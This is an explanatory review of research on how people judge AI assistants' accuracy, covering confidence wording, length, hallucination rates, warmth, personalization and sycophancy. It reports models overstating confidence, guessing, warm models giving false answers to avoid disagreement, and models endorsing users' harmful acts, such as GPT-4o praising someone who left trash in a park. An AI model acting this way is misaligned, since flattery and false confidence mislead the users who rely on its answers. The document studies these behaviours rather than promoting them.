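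The researchers used two measures. To calculate expected calibration error, they grouped users' estimates into bands and averaged the gap between the estimates and the actual accuracy in each band. If users rate ten answers at 90% and six are right, their estimates are 30 points off. If they rate another ten at 50% and five are right, the gap is zero, so their calibration error over all 20 answers is 15 points. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and perfect judgment would score 100%. Discrimination is closer to what Lee and See called resolution.

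In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares the participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence. Its last column comes from the second experiment, which varied the wording of the explanations.

| | Model's internal confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, wording matched to internal confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
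| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about three times in four, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging answers about it.

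On the multiple-choice questions, users mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from every level of the models' internal confidence, so hard ones were more common than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about trivia in general but 22 points too high for this selection. But the gap was smaller for GPT-3.5 (63% and 55%) and almost absent for PaLM 2 (51% and 50%), although PaLM 2's users had the largest calibration error. The selection also doesn't explain why users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

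The researchers suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the model's internal confidence warrants. Developers train models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to prefer long and detailed replies, so training may reward explanations that are too convincing. Alternatively, a model that has already named an answer may continue with text that fits it, much as people find more merit in an option once they have picked it. The experiments didn't test either idea. If the second is right, an explanation supports the answer but gives little information about how the model reached it.

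### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. They varied this wording independently of whether the answer was right. For all three models, the 179 participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident.

The wording did not indicate whether an answer was correct, so following it did not help participants. Their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was about 54% with long explanations and 57% when the reply gave no reasons. Participants in the first experiment, who saw no such wording, had reached 59% or 60%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it fits the idea that an uninformative cue can draw attention away from better ones.

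The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the table shows, users' calibration error fell and their discrimination rose for every model. Matched wording closed about two-thirds of the gap in discrimination between users and model for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2.

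This was a simulation, so no participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout. Real users might do better, since they could learn over time that "not sure" was informative, but they might also get tired of reading it. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results in the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried, calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20 points and discrimination was 65%, still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations in a more or less confident style, produced similar improvements.

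Better judgments of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and matched wording didn't improve their accuracy. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were right about as often as the model was (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

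If a model is 40% likely to be right on a question with four options, each of the other three is 20% likely on average. A user with no knowledge of her own should therefore follow the model even when it admits doubt. The warning becomes useful when she can do something else, such as look the answer up or ask a pharmacist. The participants had only their own limited knowledge to fall back on.

These results qualify the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that expressions of doubt made people more accurate. Such expressions can improve decisions when users have a better source to consult, but may do nothing for users who have no alternative. They also improve calibration only to the extent that the model's own confidence is informative, as it was for all three models.

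Making a model express doubt can also damage its explanation. One question in the study was about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 chose the correct answer, that the two carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers told the model to write that it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which can't happen to carts that are stuck together. A short version of the explanation ended by naming a wrong option. The wording of such a reply may match the model's confidence, but the user still gets a bad reason for the doubt.

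### Length and fluency

The second experiment also varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while replies that stated only the answer and a level of confidence had about nine. Users trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than replies with no explanation, but long explanations didn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination differed only slightly (54% versus 57%), and the data favored no real difference by about four to one.

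The explanations were longer than the nine-word replies and also gave reasons, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of length. Comparing long and short explanations is a better test because both give reasons. That comparison supports Steyvers and colleagues' conclusion that users were reading superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They note that people do the same with human writing. In an experiment on academic peer review, readers found longer reviews more persuasive than shorter ones containing the same information.

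Length may be a fair cue to knowledge in conversation between people, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say. A language model can write a long answer whether or not it is right. In this experiment, the length of a reply depended on whether the researchers had asked for as few words as possible, so the results don't show whether models write more when they are right if given no instruction about length. They do show that a developer can raise users' trust in every answer, right or wrong, by letting the model write longer ones.

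Fluency works in a similar way, although the evidence on chatbots is thinner. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer in which readers judged people who wrote with needlessly long words to be less intelligent. This suggests that readers take easy reading as a sign of ability. That can be a reasonable guess about a human writer, since people who understand a subject often explain it more clearly.

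Current language models write fluently about almost everything, including things they get wrong, so fluency is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It can still raise users' trust in all answers, although participants in the January 2024 experiment trusted ChatGPT's paragraphs about as much as extracts from web pages.

### When a confident answer turns out to be wrong

A firm tone persuades users at first, but it lowers their trust if they discover a mistake. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied how trust changes over many interactions with a system that states its confidence in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). As few as five confident but wrong answers caused a notable drop in trust, which persisted over later interactions. People and the system also performed worse together, because users with little trust gained less from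 the system's help.

A slow recovery of trust after confident errors doesn't prove that users overreact to them, because the Beta–Binomial model also predicts a lasting loss of trust. Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 95% of the time when it sounds certain, and she holds that belief as strongly as if she had seen 20 such answers, 19 right and one wrong. After five confident mistakes, her estimate falls to 19 out of 25, or 76%. If every confident answer is correct from then on, she needs 35 of them to return to 90% and 95 to return to 95%. The higher her initial expectation, the more correct answers it takes to restore it.

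Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that when the system's stated confidence was unreliable for one type of question, users learned to trust it less on that type, an example of functional specificity.

Trust fell in these experiments because users found out about the errors. An assistant that sounds certain about everything will therefore lose users' trust mainly where they can check its answers.

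### Conversational delivery and the option to check

A reply can be conversational without being long or firm, and it can adapt to the user without being warm. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false information. They told 477 participants that the study was helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, received a false answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated its credibility. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

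The more conversational version earned more trust. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment or of recognizing emotions. A conversational style made participants less likely to apply it. But whether ginger cures cancer is a question of fact, and a user who decides that an assistant is less mechanical than she thought has no more reason than before to trust its medical claims.

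In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbots that did better than one-line hints could answer objections. Participants in Liao and Sundar's study sent only one question, so the increase in trust can't have come from a long exchange of arguments, and style seems to have some effect by itself.

The experiment also tested ways to make people more careful. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. One of these had to press it before continuing, and the other could choose whether to press it. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell among participants who used the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice used it.

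It isn't surprising that the icon did little, since a warning that looks the same on every answer can't show which answers are wrong, and people soon learn to ignore it. The check gives feedback on one particular answer. But people who chose to press the optional button may have been more suspicious to begin with, which could partly explain their lower trust, so the group that had to press it is a fairer test.

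A larger limitation is that the assistant was always wrong, so any drop in trust was an improvement, and an intervention that made people distrust everything would have looked successful. To test whether checking improves calibration, researchers would also have to include true answers and see whether people still trusted them. Participants rated credibility after one exchange, so the study also doesn't show how many would have acted on the advice, or would still press the button after many questions.

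### How often models guess

Even a user who has learned exactly what one assistant's confidence is worth may go wrong with the next. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures how often each of them guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Models can answer or admit that they don't know. The company calls its measure the hallucination rate and defines it as

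wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 10% means that the model gave a wrong answer to one in ten of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

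A user who reads an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, given that the model chose to answer. We can work this out using the company's other figures, which include a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and gives wrong answers to half the questions it doesn't get right, which implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. The table shows the results for three models, rounded to whole numbers.

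| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Suppose a woman has used Gemini 4 Argon for questions like these and has learned that it often declines to answer, but is almost always right when it does. She has good reason to stop checking its answers. If she then switches to Claude Opus 5.5 and still doesn't check, about one answer in five will be wrong, although she expects one in 25. She would probably find out if she checked ten answers, since at least one would be wrong about 90% of the time, but she has learned to think checking is unnecessary.

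Someone who switches in the other direction makes the opposite mistake and keeps checking everything out of habit when he no longer needs to. He may also think the new assistant is worse because it often refuses to answer. He would be partly right, since it answers fewer of the questions correctly. Which assistant serves him better depends on how bad a wrong answer would be for him compared with no answer.

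These are hard questions, and the company removed some that had become too easy for the models, so error rates for everyday questions should be much lower. The definition also doesn't cover tone, so a model that often guesses could still warn users by wording its guesses cautiously. But a refusal is the clearest way an assistant can express doubt, and getting an answer instead of a refusal is a much better sign that the answer is right with some models than with others.

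The same product can also change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Two months later, it rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Between Google's Argon and Carbon, the rate rose from 4% to 11%, while the share of questions answered correctly rose by ten points. A user who judged Carbon by how many more questions it answered correctly would probably trust it more, and would be unlikely to notice that the answers it gave were somewhat more likely to be wrong.

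## Warm and personalized replies

An assistant's reply can also be friendly or personalized. A friendly reply might open with "Great question!", add a smiling emoji and end by offering more help. A personalized one might use football to explain compound interest to a man who once mentioned his team. These touches don't make the answer more likely to be right, but a long-standing theory in psychology suggests why they could make people trust the assistant more.

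### Judgments of warmth and competence

*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) reports that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a person's intentions and includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence concerns the ability to act on those intentions and includes intelligence and skill. People judge warmth first, perhaps because knowing whether a stranger is a friend or an enemy is more urgent than knowing how capable they are.

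Warmth could raise trust in an assistant without any evidence that the assistant is accurate. People trust an advisor partly because they believe the advisor means well, and a friendly manner suggests goodwill. People also tend to think someone they find warm is more competent, though this halo effect is modest. Someone kind who wants to help can still be wrong, for example about the dose of a medicine.

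The theory also gives reasons to expect a small effect, or even a negative one. Fiske and colleagues note that anyone can act friendly when it suits them, so people treat friendliness as weak evidence of character. A single unkind act counts heavily. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, describes stereotypes that present groups as warm but incompetent, or as competent but cold. A chatbot that fills its replies with emojis could likewise seem friendly but not very capable.

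People judge machines on warmth and competence too. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants, who saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' goals matched human interests. *The silicon service spectrum* (2024) found that people perceive chatbots mainly in terms of warmth and competence.

Telling people whose interests an AI wants to serve can strongly affect how much they trust it. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 Americans play a trust game with real payoffs. Participants could send up to ten tokens to another player. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the other player decided how much to return. Participants sent an average of 3.5 tokens to an AI agent described as wanting what was best for itself, and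 6.3 to one described as wanting what was best for the participant. When the other player was human, the same change in description raised the average from 4.9 to 6.3.

In this game, the return depends almost entirely on the other player's goodwill, so it makes sense to care about their intentions. The researchers also stated those intentions outright, whereas a chatbot's cheerful tone only hints at them. When a user asks a chatbot a factual question, its ability should matter more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's competence from minimal to medium increased trust ratings by 1.97 points, while the same step in warmth increased them by 0.54. Raising warmth further, from medium to maximal, made no significant difference.

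### A friendly chatbot with wrong answers

Three researchers in the Netherlands tested a friendly tone in two experiments, with results that seem to conflict. In the first, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), they asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, one question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which was right, or Asian elephants, which was wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

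Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers so that only the style differed. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the subject further.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = .030). If half the users of a neutral chatbot accepted a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the users of a warm one would. The estimate for right answers was almost the same, with odds about 1.9 times as high (p = .057), although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that only the effect on wrong answers was significant. Warmth seems to have made people agree more whether or not the chatbot was right, but this is uncertain because the effect on all the answers together wasn't significant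 (p = .077).

Warmth had no clear effect on participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Participants could have agreed with more wrong answers without becoming less accurate, because each question had three wrong options and the chatbot suggested only one of them. Someone who switched to the chatbot's answer from a different wrong option would have been wrong either way. The study may also have been too small to detect the harm, since the estimated effect was a drop in accuracy.

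Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on who they were. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, but they reported this trust only at the end, so some may have lost trust because they had checked and found mistakes. Participants were just as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, so their effort wasn't focused on the answers that needed checking. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether they checked.

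Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust its answers. Three said it had increased their trust, and four took it as a bad sign, including one who found the chatbot often wrong despite its "very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers conclude that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because people leave out many things when they answer an open question. The sample may also be unusual, since most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension.

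### A personalized assistant against the experts

The second experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used an invented city, Harborview, that was planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had assessed the risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 British participants read the assessment, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants made the decision and rated their confidence again.

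Every assistant used the same counterarguments, but their style varied in two ways. Warm assistants praised the question and used emojis. Personalized ones mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that background. The researchers call this contextualization, because it puts a message in a familiar context without changing its substance. The table shows the results for the four combinations.

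| Assistant | Rated warmth (1–7) | Rated honesty (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, not personalized | 4.2 | 5.1 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personalized | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not personalized | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personalized | 5.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personalization reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding warmth or personalization alone cut this effect by more than half, while adding both cut it by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Averaged across assistants with and without personalization, warmth changed the effect by less than two points, which could easily be chance, so the results don't show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive. The researchers had set out to measure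 how much the two cues would increase persuasion, so the pattern in which each cue weakens the assistant only when the other is absent needs to be replicated.

Neither cue clearly changed what participants decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to a neutral assistant, the same share as after talking to a warm one. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it.

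Yazan and colleagues take these figures to mean that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to experts. But the assistant spoke last, and the experts couldn't reply. The same counterarguments on a printed page might also have changed many minds, but the experiment didn't test this. Since neither side had a correct answer, the experiment also can't show whether switching was a mistake.

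Trust didn't rise with warmth or personalization either. The researchers asked participants whether they felt secure and comfortable relying on the assistant, and whether it was honest, unbiased and had integrity. They call the second measure "competent trust". In Fiske and colleagues' theory, honesty is part of warmth rather than competence, so friendliness should have had a good chance of raising this score. But the friendlier assistants scored slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance.

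As in other experiments, participants' trust in the assistant only partly matched their reliance on it. Those who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less honest but were more likely to follow it. They may have judged its arguments on their merits despite having a low opinion of it as a source, or they may have been too confident in their ability to judge those arguments.

### What personalization can and can't improve

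Earlier studies that Yazan and colleagues review disagree about whether personalization makes an AI more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that a personalized GPT-4 persuaded people on political topics more successfully than human opponents did. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found personalization ineffective in a study with 77,000 participants. Lin and colleagues (2025) first identified personalization as the most effective strategy in three experiments, but when they added a group that received no personalized answers, its results didn't differ significantly from those of the personalized group. Some of personalization's apparent success may therefore come from the model's ordinary arguments.

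Personalization can also make replies less persuasive. In the flood experiment, personalized replies were about 119 words long, compared with 98 for the others, and the added references were unrelated to the budget. Irrelevant details can weaken the impact of relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Dilution can't fully explain the results, since personalization added just as many words to the warm replies without making them less persuasive.

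Personalization affects accuracy when it changes the content of the advice. Suppose a man with kidney disease asks which painkiller to take. If the assistant takes his illness into account, its advice is more likely to be right for him. Comparing painkillers to fishing tackle because he likes fishing doesn't improve the advice. Since both replies use details about him, he may trust the fishing comparison more than he should.

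Users can also personalize an assistant themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with eight sliders during conversations about topics such as stress and nightmares. Participants valued the control and reported greater trust, although a chatbot's personality settings don't indicate how often it is right.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

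One experiment suggests that a warm tone makes people agree more with a chatbot, while the other found no effect on decisions. Chance could explain much of this difference. The first study's data are compatible with anything from slightly higher odds of agreement to odds nearly four times as high. In the second, the number of people who switched is compatible with odds of switching from about 40% lower to about 60% higher with a warm assistant. A small positive effect of warmth would fit both results, though the comparison is rough because the studies measured different decisions.

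Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain. In the first experiment, participants whose search results contradicted the chatbot had to choose between the two, and a friendly tone may have swayed them. In the second, a bad decision had no consequences, so participants may not have worried about being wrong. But the stakes were also low in the first experiment, where a right answer earned only ten pence, and participants in the second should have been very uncertain because they knew nothing about the invented city. Neither experiment varied uncertainty, so the explanation remains untested.

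The way the researchers made the assistant sound warm may have mattered too. In both experiments, it praised the question and used cheerful phrases and emojis, which may suit trivia about dolphins better than questions about a city's flood defenses. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which smiling emoticons in formal messages made the writer seem less competent and no warmer. Praise and personal references may also have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

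Different kinds of warmth may affect trust differently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, trust rose when a model showed that it understood a person's feelings, but not when it seemed to share them. An assistant that recognizes why a user is worried may be more convincing than one that fills its replies with heart emojis.

Participants already found the neutral assistants fairly warm, rating them 4.8 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second, both above the middle of the scale. Adding greetings and emojis raised the warmth ratings by about 0.9 points in each experiment. If trust stops rising once an assistant is moderately warm, this could explain why the extra warmth did so little for trust in the second experiment. It can't explain why the two experiments had different results, because the neutral assistants were about equally warm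 in both.

Differences in personality among ordinary chatbots may generally have only small effects on trust. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities and found no significant overall difference in trust, although people trusted pessimistic chatbots slightly less than optimistic ones. A truly cold or rude assistant might lose much more trust, as the theory predicts, but neither experiment by Yazan and colleagues included one.

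### How training for warmth affects accuracy

In both experiments, the researchers changed the tone of the replies but kept the substance the same. Training a model to be warmer may also change the substance. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning, and compared it with the original model.

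The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test and the model. Training for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The average increase was smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, or the "up to 30% less accurate" in a press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

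Some of the errors looked like attempts to avoid disagreement. When the researchers asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. A warm model replied that there were many different opinions about the missions.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original ones in each case.

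| What the user added to the question | Additional errors by warm models |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| An expression of admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A warm model is therefore more likely than the original model to give a false answer to someone who writes that she feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. She may also be less likely to question a comforting reply, though the study didn't test this.

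Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and the test conditions, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm versions'. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the harm, rather than fine-tuning itself, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth.

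The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't fully explain their extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Just telling a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects. The researchers suggest that models may learn the conflict between warmth and honesty from human writing, where people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. Or the people who rate replies during training may reward kind answers over correct ones. All five models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training may be able to avoid the problem.

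### Warmth as a cue to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how models answered, not whether people trusted the answers. But even if warmth has no effect on trust, users of a less accurate assistant will accept more wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and its users accept half of those wrong answers, or 10. If training it to be warm raises the number of wrong answers to 27, users who accept the same share will accept 13 or 14. If warmth also doubles the odds that they accept a wrong answer, as *The Decision to Verify* suggests, they will accept about 18. Neither study measured both effects, and the effect on acceptance is much less certain than the effect on accuracy.

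For someone choosing between an original model and a version trained to be warmer, warmth would be a sign of lower accuracy, not higher as people might expect, because the warmer model makes more errors. But if a developer only adds greetings and emojis to finished answers, as in *The Decision to Verify*, warmth is unrelated to accuracy. Users can't tell from a friendly reply whether the developer trained the model to be warmer or only decorated its answers.

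Most people use a single version of an assistant and have to decide which of its answers to accept. Warmth is a useful cue only if that assistant's friendlier replies are right more or less often than its plainer ones. Comparing warm models with the originals doesn't test this, because a model trained to be warm could make more mistakes overall while sounding equally kind in its right and wrong answers.

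## Praise and agreement

A friendly assistant may also praise its users or agree with them. Praise is a favorable judgment of a person or their work, such as "What a thoughtful question!" Agreement means endorsing what the person believes. An assistant can do either without the other. If a man says that vitamin C cures colds, it could call him well informed but tell him he is mistaken, or it could just reply "Yes, it does." Researchers call either one sycophancy when a model offers it regardless of the facts.

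Agreement can mislead users about an assistant's accuracy more than praise can, because it looks much more like proof that their answer is correct. Few people would take a compliment as proof of that.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is good evidence when it comes from someone who worked out the answer independently. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of her answer to a two-option question. An advisor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to hers, gives the same answer. The chance that both are right is 56%, and the chance that both are wrong is 6%. Once they agree, she should therefore be 90% sure of her answer, and equally sure that the advisor was right this time.

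Now suppose the advisor is an assistant that repeats whatever view she expresses. Her answer is still only 70% likely to be right. If she mistakes the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion, she will be 20 percentage points too confident in her answer and will credit the assistant with accuracy it hasn't shown. Without feedback, nothing corrects either mistake. As she trusts the assistant more, its agreement makes her surer of her answers, which in turn makes the assistant seem more accurate.

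Most assistants fall somewhere between these two cases. The table also includes one that repeats her view half the time and otherwise gives an independent answer that is right 80% of the time.

| Assistant | Agrees with her | She is right when it agrees | She is right when it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always independent | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| Repeats her view half the time | 81% | 78% | 37% |
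| Always repeats her view | 100% | 70% | (never disagrees) |

Sycophancy makes this assistant's agreement less informative, but its disagreement is as informative as before because it disagrees only when it answers independently. A user who suspects sycophancy should therefore take disagreement more seriously than agreement. The experiments described earlier suggest that people without feedback tend to do the opposite, rating advisors who agree with them as more accurate.

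Very frequent agreement should itself make a user suspicious. Someone who is right 70% of the time would disagree with a perfect advisor on 30% of questions. If her assistant agrees with her on 95% of them, it can be right on at most 75%. But she can conclude this only if she knows how often she is wrong, and users who never get feedback usually don't. An overconfident user may mistake constant agreement for competence.

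The usual measures of reliance don't detect the harm caused by an assistant that always agrees with its user. A persuasion rate measures how often users switch to the assistant's answer when the two disagree, and this user never has a different answer to switch to. The harm is to her confidence and to what she does because of it.

### How often models agree with their users

Models differ greatly in how often they give in to a user who insists on something false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. The models affirmed the statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

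Models agree far more readily when people ask whether they did the right thing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It can occur even when the model contradicts what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

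The researchers tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

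On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, or 48 percentage points higher. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, although the abstract's wording, "49% more often than humans", sounds like a smaller gap. The models also endorsed 51% of the actions that the Reddit community had condemned, and 47% of the harmful or dishonest ones.

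One Reddit user left trash hanging from a tree in a park with no trash cans. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the most popular human reply explained that visitors there are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The percentages for general requests and harmful acts exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only about 29% of replies to general requests and 22% of replies about harmful acts took a clear side, so a model that gave balanced answers to most questions could still have a very high endorsement rate. In the Reddit comparison, the human rate is 0% because the researchers selected posts on which the community's verdict went against the poster. The 51% is therefore the rate at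 which models contradicted that verdict, and it doesn't measure how much more lenient models are than people in general. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers.

### Praise and agreement varied separately

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested praise and agreement separately. In their experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The researchers chose this topic because opinion was closely split in an earlier test, with 45% of people in favor and 40% against.

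Every chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. An agreeing chatbot then gave arguments only for the participant's side, while a balanced one kept presenting both. Half of each kind were complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial or insincere, or had pretended in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

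| Chatbot's tone | Agreed with the participant | Presented both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The two effects canceled out on average, so a study that varied only agreement might have found no effect.

Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single pleasant cue at face value but become suspicious when several occur together. A chatbot that both praises and agrees looks as if it is trying to please. One participant compared it to a "yes man", and 26 participants who talked to this version expressed similar doubts. A chatbot that never pays compliments seems to have no such motive, so people may take its agreement as sincere. One participant's neutral chatbot had been instructed to agree with him, but he doubted that it was programmed to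 do so and wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

The results for trust are less direct. Sun and Wang used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. They found three such paths to trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise:

- Through authenticity, agreement did less for trust when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.
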